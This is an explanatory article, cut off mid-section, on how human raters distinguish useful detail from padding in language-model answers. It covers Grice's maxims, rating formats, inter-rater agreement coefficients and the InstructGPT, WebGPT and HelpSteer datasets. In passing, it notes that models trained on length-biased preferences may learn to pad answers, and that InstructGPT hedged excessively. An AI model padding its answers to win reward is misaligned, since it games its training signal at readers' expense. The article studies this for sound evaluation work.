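# How human raters score useful detail and padding in language-model answers

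## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers to what people type. To find out how good the answers are, researchers and companies ask people, called human raters, to read and score them. Researchers use the scores to compare systems. Developers also use them to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict raters' scores and then supplies the scores for training other models.

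Most answers contain more than the fact the person wanted, and some of the extra material helps while some only makes the answer take longer to read. Besides judging correctness, raters have to tell the two apart, often without knowing who asked the question or why.

### One answer, taken apart

Suppose someone asks how long to hard-boil an egg, and a model replies: "Boil it for about ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water, or the yolk will go on cooking and may turn grey-green at the edge. A large egg contains about six grams of protein. Brown eggs need two minutes longer than white ones. So, for a hard yolk, ten minutes is the time to aim for."

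The opening sentence is the core answer because it directly answers the question. The advice about cold water is a useful addition because it helps anyone who wants a decent boiled egg, though the question did not call for it. The protein figure and the last sentence, which repeats the first, are padding, meaning content the asker would not miss. The claim about brown eggs is an error, since shell colour does not affect cooking time.

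Now suppose the asker is planning snacks for a week of athletic training and wants to eat more protein. The question and reply are unchanged, but the protein figure is now a useful addition. The repeated sentence is still padding, and the brown-egg claim is still false. A rater who sees only the question and answer has to guess the asker's purpose before classifying the protein sentence, and two careful raters can guess differently.

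An error can be in the core answer, as a wrong boiling time would be, or in the extra material, as the brown-egg claim is. A cook who doesn't know the claim is false will take it for a useful addition and may act on it, which makes it worse than padding of the same length.

### Grice's maxims and where they stop

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) is the usual starting point for thinking about how much a speaker should say. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, treated conversation as a cooperative activity and set out maxims that people normally expect one another to follow. Two of them concern quantity. Speakers should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and they should give no more than that. A third, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant." An answer to a cook that leaves out the boiling time breaks the first of these maxims, and one that includes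 the protein figure breaks the other two.

Grice compared the quantity maxims to mending a car. If a person needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. The comparison works because the job determines the number. People rarely specify how much detail they want when they ask a language model a question, and Grice ties the right amount to the purpose of the exchange, which raters often have to guess.

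Grice called the rule against saying too much "disputable", since a speaker who says too much might only be wasting time, not failing to cooperate. But surplus information can raise side issues, and hearers may look for a point in it that was never there, as when a cook wonders what protein has to do with boiling. Grice also suspected that the rule was unnecessary, because a speaker who stays relevant will not say too much anyway. Judging excess would then depend entirely on judging relevance, and Grice found it "exceedingly difficult" to settle what kinds of relevance there are and how relevance shifts as a conversation goes on. In another of Grice's examples, someone mixing a cake has no use for an oven cloth, though it might be welcome later. The advice about cold water is similar, because the asker will need it in ten minutes.

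Later critics pressed this point against Grice's theory of how hearers work out unstated meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that there are normally many ways to contribute what a conversation requires, and that people often talk for purposes other than exchanging information. The objection applies equally to raters scoring answers. The maxims cover the right considerations, but raters must still judge where useful addition ends and padding begins.

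A test for children shows how fine that judgement can be. Surian and colleagues published it in 1996, and Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) adapted it for small language models in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* In the original, children heard two puppets answer the same question and picked out the one that gave the silly answer. Asked to name a best friend, one puppet says that it is John, who goes to the same school. The other says that it is Peter, who wears clothes. Both add a detail that the question did not ask for, as people often do, but only the second answer is silly. The eight typically developing children in the study, six or seven years old on average, caught every false or irrelevant answer, 78% of the answers with redundant information and only 58% of the uninformative ones, when guessing would give 50%. Eight children are too few for a firm conclusion, and adults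 may differ, but the results suggest that raters may find redundant and uninformative answers harder to spot than false or irrelevant ones.

Researchers do ask adults to apply the maxims. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) turned them into yes/no labels for answers to questions from the discussion site Reddit. A language model assigned the labels, and two people then checked whether each label was correct in a sample of 150 answers. Among the maxims, the two checkers differed most over relation, where one accepted 51% of the model's labels and the other 73%. The quantity label covers both unnecessary detail and omissions, so a "no" doesn't show whether the answer says too much or too little.

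### Padding, verbosity and incompleteness

Grice put a separate instruction, to be brief and avoid "unnecessary prolixity", under the heading of manner, which concerns how a speaker says something rather than what they say. The distinction helps raters tell verbosity from padding. Verbosity is length and wordiness relative to what the question called for, whether or not the extra words are useful, so four hundred words on boiling an egg are verbose even if a cook could use all of them. A short answer can still contain padding, as "Ten minutes, and eggs are delicious" does. An editor can delete padding, but a long-winded sentence that contains the core answer needs rewriting.

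An answer is complete if it contains everything required, and a padded answer can still be incomplete. For example, an answer might praise eggs for three paragraphs and never give a cooking time. Cutting the praise would remove the padding, but the time would still be missing. Incompleteness is also harder to spot than padding, because raters have to know roughly what a full answer would contain to notice what is missing.

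A word count alone cannot show whether an answer is padded or too brief. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of language models that send one another messages to act on, found only small correlations between the length of a message and the success of the action that followed. The shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones, and the paper concludes that being too brief "is not a matter of length alone". The result applies only loosely to human readers because the models were exchanging instructions, but it is a reason not to substitute a length limit for a judgement about content.

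### The basic rating formats

Most rating tasks use one of three formats, or some mixture of them.

With a yes/no box, raters respond to a plain question, such as whether an answer contains any irrelevant material. The rating is quick to give and easy to interpret, but it is the same for one stray clause as for three stray paragraphs.

A five-point scale lets raters score how much of a quality, such as relevance, an answer has. A 4 is better than a 3, but raters may disagree about what a 3 looks like unless they have been given a description of it. For a five-sentence answer to a question about boiling eggs, one rater may give a 4 for relevance because most of the answer is about boiling eggs, while another may give a 2 because two of the sentences could be cut.

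When comparing two answers, the rater reads both and picks the better one. Raters can do this without agreeing on what a score of 3 means. But the choice doesn't show how good either answer is, since both may be good or both may be full of padding. It also doesn't show the rater's reason, because a rater who prefers the longer answer may have liked the useful additions or may have been impressed by the length.

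Raters can use any of these formats to judge an answer overall, on one criterion such as correctness or relevance, or one sentence at a time. Judging single sentences takes less reading per judgement but requires many more judgements.

### Agreement beyond chance

There is no answer key for padding, so researchers have two or more people rate the same answers separately and measure how often they agree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that agreement shows the rating process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but does not guarantee them. For example, two raters who both assume the asker is a cook will agree that an answer's protein figure is padding, but both will be wrong if the asker was counting protein.

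The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that get the same label from both raters. That figure can be flattering. If hardly any answers contain padding, two raters who tick "none" every time without reading will agree on everything. Chance-corrected coefficients are meant to deal with this, and the best known of them, kappa, has the form

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

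where expected agreement is the share of answers on which the raters would agree by guessing. The denominator is the room for improvement above guessing, and kappa is the fraction of that room that the raters filled. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Negative values mean that the raters agreed less often than guessing would produce.

Ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 on a five-point scale as the same failure as a 1 against a 5, which seems harsh. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures. With quadratic weighting, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two scores. If the penalty for the largest possible gap, four points, is 1, then the penalty is a quarter for a two-point gap and a sixteenth for a one-point gap. Weighting can change the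 result considerably. If two raters each use all five scores equally often, agree exactly on half of the answers and differ by one point on the other half, their ordinary kappa is 0.375 and their quadratically weighted kappa is 0.875.

The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses how often each rater gives each label. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and pools their label frequencies. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater picks every label equally often. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement and can be used with missing ratings and ordered scales. Gwet's AC1 assumes less guessing the more one label dominates.

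### The same ratings, three different figures

Suppose two raters label each of 100 answers for padding, using "none" or "some". Both choose "none" for 90 answers and "some" for 2. They disagree on the other 8, where only the first rater sees padding in 4 and only the second sees it in the other 4. Observed agreement is 92 out of 100, or 0.92.

Each rater used "none" 94 times and "some" 6 times, so expected agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. The observed agreement of 0.92 is only slightly higher, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Fleiss' kappa is the same here because the two raters used the labels in the same proportions, and Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same. Randolph's kappa sets expected agreement for two labels at 0.5, regardless of how often the raters use each one, which gives (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

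AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet reasoned that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess only some of the time. Since guesses would spread the labels evenly, an uneven spread suggests that the raters guessed little. For two labels, the expected chance agreement is therefore twice the product of their average shares, here 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

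Researchers disagree about which figure to trust. Gwet bases his case against kappa on examples such as one in which two raters classify 125 people, agreeing that 118 are positive and disagreeing on the other 7. They agree 94% of the time, but Scott's pi, the two-rater forerunner of Fleiss' kappa, is slightly below zero. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found the same pattern in practice when three evaluators classified 57 medical trials. Observed agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 0.84, while Cohen's kappa (in a version for several raters) was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1.

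That advice is hard to accept for padding. In the worked example, at least one rater saw padding in ten answers, but the two raters agreed on only two of those ten. This should worry anyone using the ratings to find padding, and the 0.91 figure doesn't reveal it. Something similar happened with the medical trials, where one of the three evaluators classed all 57 as "individual", so there was no trial that all three classed as "community". In the table below, observed agreement stays at 0.92 and the disagreements stay split 4 and 4, while the number of answers that both raters mark as "some" changes.

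| Answers that both raters mark "some" | 46 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that both raters mark "none" | 46 | 90 | 92 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Positive agreement on "some" | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The three coefficients are equal when half the answers contain padding. In the last column, AC1 is 0.91 even though the raters never agree that an answer contains padding.

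The bottom row is a measure that Pawar and colleagues reported instead of Cohen's kappa, which they considered unreliable for their unevenly distributed labels. For each label, it is twice the number of answers to which both raters gave the label, divided by the sum of the number of times each rater gave it. It doesn't correct for chance, but it shows whether the raters can find the same padding.

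Agreement figures from studies that used different coefficients therefore cannot be ranked against each other. The raters in a study that reports an AC1 of 0.91 may have been no better than those in a study that reports a kappa of 0.29, and, as the example shows, the ratings may even be identical. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), people scored the output of three language models on several criteria. On the same scores, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.157 and AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, averaged 0.764. For the coherence of the models' justifications, alpha was just below zero, although 92% of the paired scores lay within one point of each other. Alpha was this low because it measures agreement relative to how much the scores vary, and the raters had used only a narrow band of the scale.

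Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Many papers describe a kappa as "fair", "substantial" or "almost perfect" on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, the worked example would be fair under Cohen's kappa and almost perfect under AC1. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the labels do not carry over to AC1. Even two values of Cohen's kappa need to be compared with care, because the highest and lowest values in the table come from raters who agreed equally often. If a study reports the counts behind its coefficient, as in the first two rows and the 4 and 4 split, readers can calculate whichever figure they need for a comparison.

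## The case for asking for one overall verdict

The simplest approach is to ask a rater which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is overall. This overall verdict has no separate criteria, so the rater decides how much each quality matters for the question being answered.

A rater who compares the five-sentence reply about boiling an egg with one that reads only "About ten minutes" might decide that the advice about cold water is worth the extra reading. If the question were about a drug dose, the same rater might reject the longer answer for one false sentence, however useful the rest was. Calculating an overall verdict from separate marks for correctness and relevance would require fixing the weights in advance, but the right weights change with the question.

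An overall verdict does not require an agreed list of criteria. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that raters who only compare answers do not need to learn and apply precise definitions. This helps most with long answers to open questions, which have no single correct answer to score against. It also saves time. In their study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, and about 90 minutes when they also judged each report on separate criteria.

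A direct comparison may also pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters scored two answers on several scales, including helpfulness, and then chose the better one. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of this is probably chance, because raters could not declare a tie. Three raters choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time, and when a pair had four or five raters, NVIDIA kept only the three who agreed most closely. The advantage over a scale is therefore likely to be smaller than one would infer from the 45.5% figure.

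The last argument is that giving one overall verdict resembles how users decide which answer to keep, although raters have to guess what users wanted.

### Telling raters about padding

Raters can give one overall verdict and still be told how to treat padding. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. They hired about 40 contractors, who scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and ranked the answers to the same prompt. The instructions, which OpenAI published in part, defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Their examples of helpful behaviour included "not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question".

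The next example was a warning against assuming "extraneous extra context", which mostly meant inventing facts rather than including irrelevant material. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, for instance, the model should not make up that the user is busy this week and free next weekend. The list of helpful behaviours gave raters no instruction to reward useful additions. For borderline cases, raters were to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

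These instructions come from OpenAI's final evaluations, in which raters usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Raters would normally prefer a rambling but accurate answer to a concise one with a serious error. They also ticked yes/no boxes for problems such as made-up facts and harmful advice, but there was no box for padding, so they could penalize it only through the score and the ranking.

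Instructions to raters can also unintentionally encourage padding. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. It listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging was partly caused by their telling raters to reward humility about what the model knew. They did not test this, and the overall scores alone could not have confirmed it.

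OpenAI had already given raters a more explicit order of priorities for WebGPT, a model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, asked raters to read two answers, mark how well the references supported each claim and how relevant it was, compare the answers on several qualities, and then choose the more useful one overall. For that final choice, raters were to use their own judgement but roughly follow this order:

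1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it has additional helpful information, even if that does not answer the question directly
4. how coherent it is, and whether the citations contain errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up the order in extreme cases

Useful additions therefore ranked third and padding last. Under these rules, a long answer with one good extra point and some padding should usually beat a concise answer with neither.

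For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in nine out of ten comparisons. The optional steps were marking claims and giving extra ratings, and did not include written reasons. Comparing two long answers with references still took about ten minutes on average, so the overall verdict was not a quick decision. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

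Detailed instructions make verdicts more consistent, but they may also make raters less like ordinary users. Nakano and colleagues worried about this when they compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular Reddit answers, so they hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. They trusted these results less, partly because it was harder to know why the raters chose as they did.

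### A test on research reports

The main objection to asking for one overall verdict is that a developer can't tell which quality decided it, and so learns little about what to cut from the answers.

Hwang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used expert preferences to check ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search scientific papers and write reports. Its computer-science questions come from real users. A language model grades each report on four criteria and averages the results. One criterion is the share of necessary points the report covers. Another is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question, which roughly measures how little padding there is. The other two concern whether the citations support the claims.

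Five experts took part, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, they read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of 200 sets of three reports, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare with the benchmark's grades. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs, and the benchmark's overall score matched their preferences on 51.6%.

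The relevance grade alone matched the experts' preferences on only 34.5% of pairs. Picking at random among the three possible outcomes, a win for either report or a tie, would match a third of the time. The experts may have cared little about off-topic paragraphs when they chose a favourite, or the language model may have been bad at finding them, but the preferences are not enough to tell which.

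The researchers asked experts to mark the irrelevant passages. On questions the experts had written about topics they knew very well, the language model's relevance grade matched their overall preferences on 22.7% of pairs and their relevance judgements on 54.7%. On questions close to their field, the figures were 31.7% and 43.3%. The comparison with overall preferences had evidently understated how well the model finds irrelevant passages. These results come from only 75 and 60 pairs, but they support the researchers' advice to collect separate ratings when checking a single criterion, and to use real experts when that criterion requires deep knowledge.

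Preferences worked better for ranking whole systems than for ranking individual reports. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Tau between the experts and the benchmark was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. It was 0.60 and 0.36 where the experts agreed with each other.

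However, six systems make only 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.13. Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the benchmark second. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The researchers think that putting all the reports into one format may have made Elicit's look worse than intended. The results support using preferences to rank systems, but with so few systems they are far from conclusive.

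### Averaging over many verdicts

Defenders of overall verdicts can reply that someone who only wants to know which system is better doesn't need the reason for each choice. Raters may differ in how much they notice or dislike repetition, for example, but such differences tend to cancel out over many raters and questions.

Suppose raters prefer system A to system B 55% of the time, which is 5 points above an even split. With 100 independent verdicts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 5 percentage points, so A's lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 verdicts, it is about 1.6 points, and the same lead is hard to explain as luck. Collecting more verdicts makes the ranking much more certain, even though each verdict is no more informative.

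Averaging verdicts removes only the differences between raters. If most raters favor longer answers, collecting more verdicts will measure that bias more precisely, and the system that pads its answers may win. Close contests are also harder to judge. The experts who rated research reports agreed on 57.0% of pairs when the reports came from three of the best systems, and on 64.1% when they came from one strong, one middling and one weak system.

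The reply is weaker for reward models, which have to score individual answers, but there is little sign that separate criteria help much there either. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on the final choices, and when they also had it predict some of the other ratings, its accuracy did not significantly improve. In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A model trained on the helpfulness score alone got 93.0% right, one trained on all five scales got 92.4%, and the best model trained from scratch on preferences got 92.7%. These gaps are too small to show which method is best, but developers who only want a reward model have little reason to pay for extra scales. However, the raters had filled in all five scales before choosing, which may have made their choices more careful.

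### What evaluators and datasets use now

Most evaluators of long research reports no longer rely on overall verdicts alone. Hwang and colleagues list 12 benchmarks, most of them from 2025 or 2026, whose developers checked automated grades against human judgements. For six of the benchmarks, people judged only separate criteria. For four, they also gave overall preferences, and for the other two they gave only overall preferences.

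Researchers still use overall preferences as training data. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports on the same question. They considered usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with what the asker needed, but made only one overall choice per pair. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided.

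NVIDIA's first dataset of human ratings, released in November 2023, used scales, but the company appears to have moved to overall verdicts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 pairs of answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, each with an overall preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters justified each preference in one or two sentences. But they still had criteria, because they were instructed to score both answers first on five scales: correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness.

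In a companion paper, *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA's Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued for longer written feedback because fixed scales may not capture everything worth saying about an answer. For example, a low mark for correctness does not show where the error is, which matters in an answer of thousands of words. They collected the written feedback as a separate dataset. The case for a single label is clearer in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference study, where Wang and colleagues noted that training on helpfulness alone avoids conflicts between scales and the need to combine five scores into one.

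The HelpSteer3 guidelines treat padding and verbosity differently. Raters mark down irrelevant or repeated material under coherence, and missing information under correctness. Verbosity should normally have no direct effect on the preference, because a long answer can be good. But if two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.

The released data has a very high quadratically weighted kappa of 0.89, which is a poor guide to how often two raters would agree. NVIDIA calculated it after keeping only the three closest verdicts on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those were far apart. In the earlier dataset, similar filtering, together with the removal of pairs that had no clear winner, raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

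The written reasons recover some of what an overall verdict leaves out. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% and coherence in 49.5%. They also found words about length or detail in 31.2%, despite the rule that verbosity should rarely matter. That last figure mixes praise for useful additions with complaints about padding, because the search counted "detailed" and "thorough" together with "verbose" and "concise".

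## The case for scoring the whole answer on several scales

Having raters score each quality separately is a more direct way to learn why they preferred an answer than searching their written reasons for keywords. Suppose two models answer the question about boiling an egg and both get 3 out of 5 overall, one because it makes the false claim about brown eggs and the other because it gives the boiling time twice. With separate ratings for correctness and repetition, the developer would know to fix factual errors in the first model and repetition in the second.

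Separate scales might also let a developer reward detail without rewarding length. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, complained that public datasets of human preferences did not specify what made one answer more helpful than another. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, a model trained on them may learn to write long answers whether or not the extra words help. When raters score length separately, the developer can leave that score out of the reward or subtract it.

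Scores also let developers compare answers to different questions, for instance to pick the best third of a large collection as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this benefit by training small reward models on helpfulness scores from HelpSteer and having each one select 30% of the answers to 1,123 new prompts. Models trained on the scores selected answers that human raters had scored about 0.1 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those chosen by models trained only on the differences between answers to the same prompt. The gain is small and requires only one scale, so it supports scoring answers more than it supports using several scales.

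### NVIDIA's five scales

The first two HelpSteer datasets show how scoring on several scales worked in practice, because NVIDIA published the ratings and the guidelines. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues released overall preferences instead.

For the first dataset, about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers, after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Only one rater scored each answer, so nobody can calculate how often two raters would have agreed. Wang, Dong and colleagues corrected this in *HelpSteer2* (2024) by having at least three raters score each answer. They hired about 1,000 raters through the same contractor, Scale AI. Their dataset contains 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. More than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, so the raters usually had to guess why the user had asked.

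Raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five scales.

| Scale | What a 0 means | What a 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless, misses what the user wanted | Extremely helpful, fits the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or irrelevant to the request | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Words that a child could follow | The professional language of an expert |
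| Verbosity | As short as possible | Very long, wordy or detailed for the request |

A high score for helpfulness, correctness or coherence means the answer is better in that respect, while the complexity and verbosity scores only describe the answer. NVIDIA also labelled helpfulness the "overall quality rating", so raters still gave an overall verdict alongside the other four scores. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so an answer can lose points for omissions as well as errors.

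Raters could also tick boxes for particular faults under correctness and coherence. The correctness boxes covered incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and mistakes in the question itself. The coherence boxes covered repetitions, changes of style and contradictions.

### Three places for padding

Raters had to record irrelevant material with a box under correctness and repeated material with a box under coherence. Both kinds of padding also made the answer longer, which could raise its verbosity score.

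In the five-sentence reply about boiling an egg, a rater would tick the box for irrelevant information because of the protein figure and the box for repetition because of the last sentence. The rater would also tick the box for incorrect information because of the claim about brown eggs, and would lower the correctness score. There is no box for the advice about cold water, the only useful addition, and it counts on the verbosity scale in the same way as the protein figure.

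It is also unclear how a tick should affect a score. An answer can meet the description of a 4 for correctness and still contain an irrelevant paragraph, since the description rules out only false information and missing details. Irrelevant information first appears in the description of a 1, next to invented facts. The general definition of coherence excludes repetition, but the descriptions of the five levels never mention it. Two careful raters could both notice that the egg reply gives the boiling time twice, and one could give it a 4 for coherence and the other a 3.

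On the verbosity scale, raters should give a 4 to an answer that is very long for the request, whether its length comes from "repetition and incoherency" or from "rich and insightful detail". This definition is sensible because raters can judge length without deciding whether the extra words are any good. But it also means that a padded answer and a usefully detailed one can get the same high score.

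In one of the examples that NVIDIA gave to raters, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. The answer lists 20, uses dashes instead of plus signs, and breaks off in the middle of the last item. It gets a 4 for verbosity and a 3 for both helpfulness and correctness. A developer who saw only those scores could not tell whether the answer lost points for using dashes, breaking off early or listing too many remedies.

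No scale measures useful additions separately. A rater who likes the advice about cold water might raise the helpfulness score, or the correctness score if they think a complete answer needs it. Including the advice also means the answer can't score 0 for verbosity, because that score is only for answers that provide nothing beyond the request.

In another of NVIDIA's examples, the wordier answer gets a lower helpfulness score. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness and a 0 for verbosity, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3 and a 2. Both get a 4 for correctness and for coherence. The guidelines don't explain why the second answer is less helpful. Raters could reasonably conclude that they should take off a point for harmless extra words, but the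 answer may have lost the point for ignoring the request for a yes or a no.

Useful additions earned more credit under the same project's instructions for choosing between two answers. These instructions, which Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer2-Preference, put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were to penalize irrelevant information and unnecessary verbosity under clarity, the lowest priority. In a worked example about photosynthesis, the longer answer is rated slightly better, partly because it "gives additional facts". Raters could therefore reward useful additions when choosing an answer, but they had no scale for recording them.

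### How agreement rose

At first the HelpSteer2 raters did not agree very well. The table gives quadratically weighted kappa for each scale at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clarification, review and selection | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
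| After removal of disputed answers | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Several things changed between the first and second rows. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers the earlier parts of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear. At least two people reviewed each rating. Scale AI also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with the other raters. If the first three raters were more than two points apart on helpfulness, two more scored the answer, and NVIDIA kept only the three closest ratings.

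For the third row, NVIDIA dropped every prompt for which the remaining helpfulness scores on either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the company and its contractor threw out about half of all the ratings.

Keeping only the three closest scores is sometimes easy to defend. In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues gave the example of an answer scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average is 0.8, although four of the five raters thought the answer was worthless, and keeping the three closest scores lowers it to 0. But suppose the first three raters score an answer 4, 4 and 1, and the two extra raters score it 4 and 1. NVIDIA would keep the three 4s. If the other two raters gave a 1 because of padding, the final data would leave out their scores and show perfect agreement.

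Keeping only the ratings that are closest together raises agreement even when the ratings are random. If three people pick scores from 0 to 4 at random, all three scores are within one point of each other 23% of the time. With five people, at least three of the scores are that close 89% of the time. The effect on HelpSteer2 must have been much smaller, because its average of 3.41 raters per answer implies that only about a fifth of the answers had five raters, though those were the answers on which the first three raters had disagreed most.

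It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from better rating. The slides attribute the rise to work with Scale AI on interpreting the guidelines, while the paper also lists the selection of the three closest ratings as a cause. The effect of the last step is clearer because that step involved only selection. It added 0.085 to kappa for helpfulness but only 0.012 for verbosity. NVIDIA had used the helpfulness scores to decide what to drop, and raters who agree on helpfulness can still disagree about whether an answer is too long.

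The lower kappas for verbosity and coherence may reflect how little those scores varied, rather than less careful rating. Kappa depends on how much the scores vary, and the standard deviation was 0.76 for verbosity, against 1.27 for helpfulness. Coherence scores also varied little because most of the answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4.

The selection may also have removed real differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the HelpSteer2 ratings from before filtering. They assumed that each rater preferred the answer they had scored higher for helpfulness. Raters preferred different answers on 24% of the pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to find out why. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the sample and errors in 24%, and a pair could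 have more than one cause.

Those percentages are rough because the researchers had to infer the raters' reasons and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa = 0.58). Still, if so many disputes were about the right amount of detail, dropping the most disputed ratings makes readers seem to agree about length more than they do. Wang and colleagues recognized that raters can disagree through personal preference without misunderstanding the task, which is partly why they allowed differences of up to two points.

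### What the helpfulness score followed

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. Part of the rise probably comes from averaging, which removes some of the noise that weakens correlations. Each HelpSteer2 score is the average of three ratings that NVIDIA selected for being close to each other, while each score in the first dataset came from one person.

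Correctness and helpfulness are so strongly correlated that the other scales may add little. In the first study, Wang and colleagues calculated that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so the other three scales improved the prediction by only 0.3 percentage points. Correctness may be nearly all that matters to raters, or their general impression of the answer may have influenced both scores (a halo effect).

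The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 0.256 in the first dataset to 0.060 in the second. Wang and colleagues welcomed the drop, reasoning that verbosity now influenced raters less and that models trained on the raters' scores would not learn to be long-winded. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but also with others that matter for reducing padding.

Raters may prefer answers of medium length. Suppose there are equally many answers at each of five levels of verbosity, and that the average helpfulness scores from the shortest level to the longest are 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. Length matters to these raters, but the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is zero because correlation measures only a straight-line trend, and these scores rise and then fall. If the dataset contained only the three shorter levels, the same preferences would produce a correlation of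 0.98. In the actual datasets, the average answer grew from 497 characters to 1,493, so such a preference could explain at least some of the fall in correlation.

Raters could also have been rewarding useful detail and punishing padding. Both make an answer more verbose, so their effects on its score could cancel out. Opposing preferences could also cancel out if some raters liked long answers and others disliked them, as the disputed pairs suggest. A correlation between scores and a single verbosity scale cannot distinguish these explanations from indifference to length.

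### Turning five scores into one

A reward model trained on several scales predicts several scores, but most training methods need a single number. For the larger of the two HelpSteer2 reward models, Wang and colleagues combined the predictions like this:

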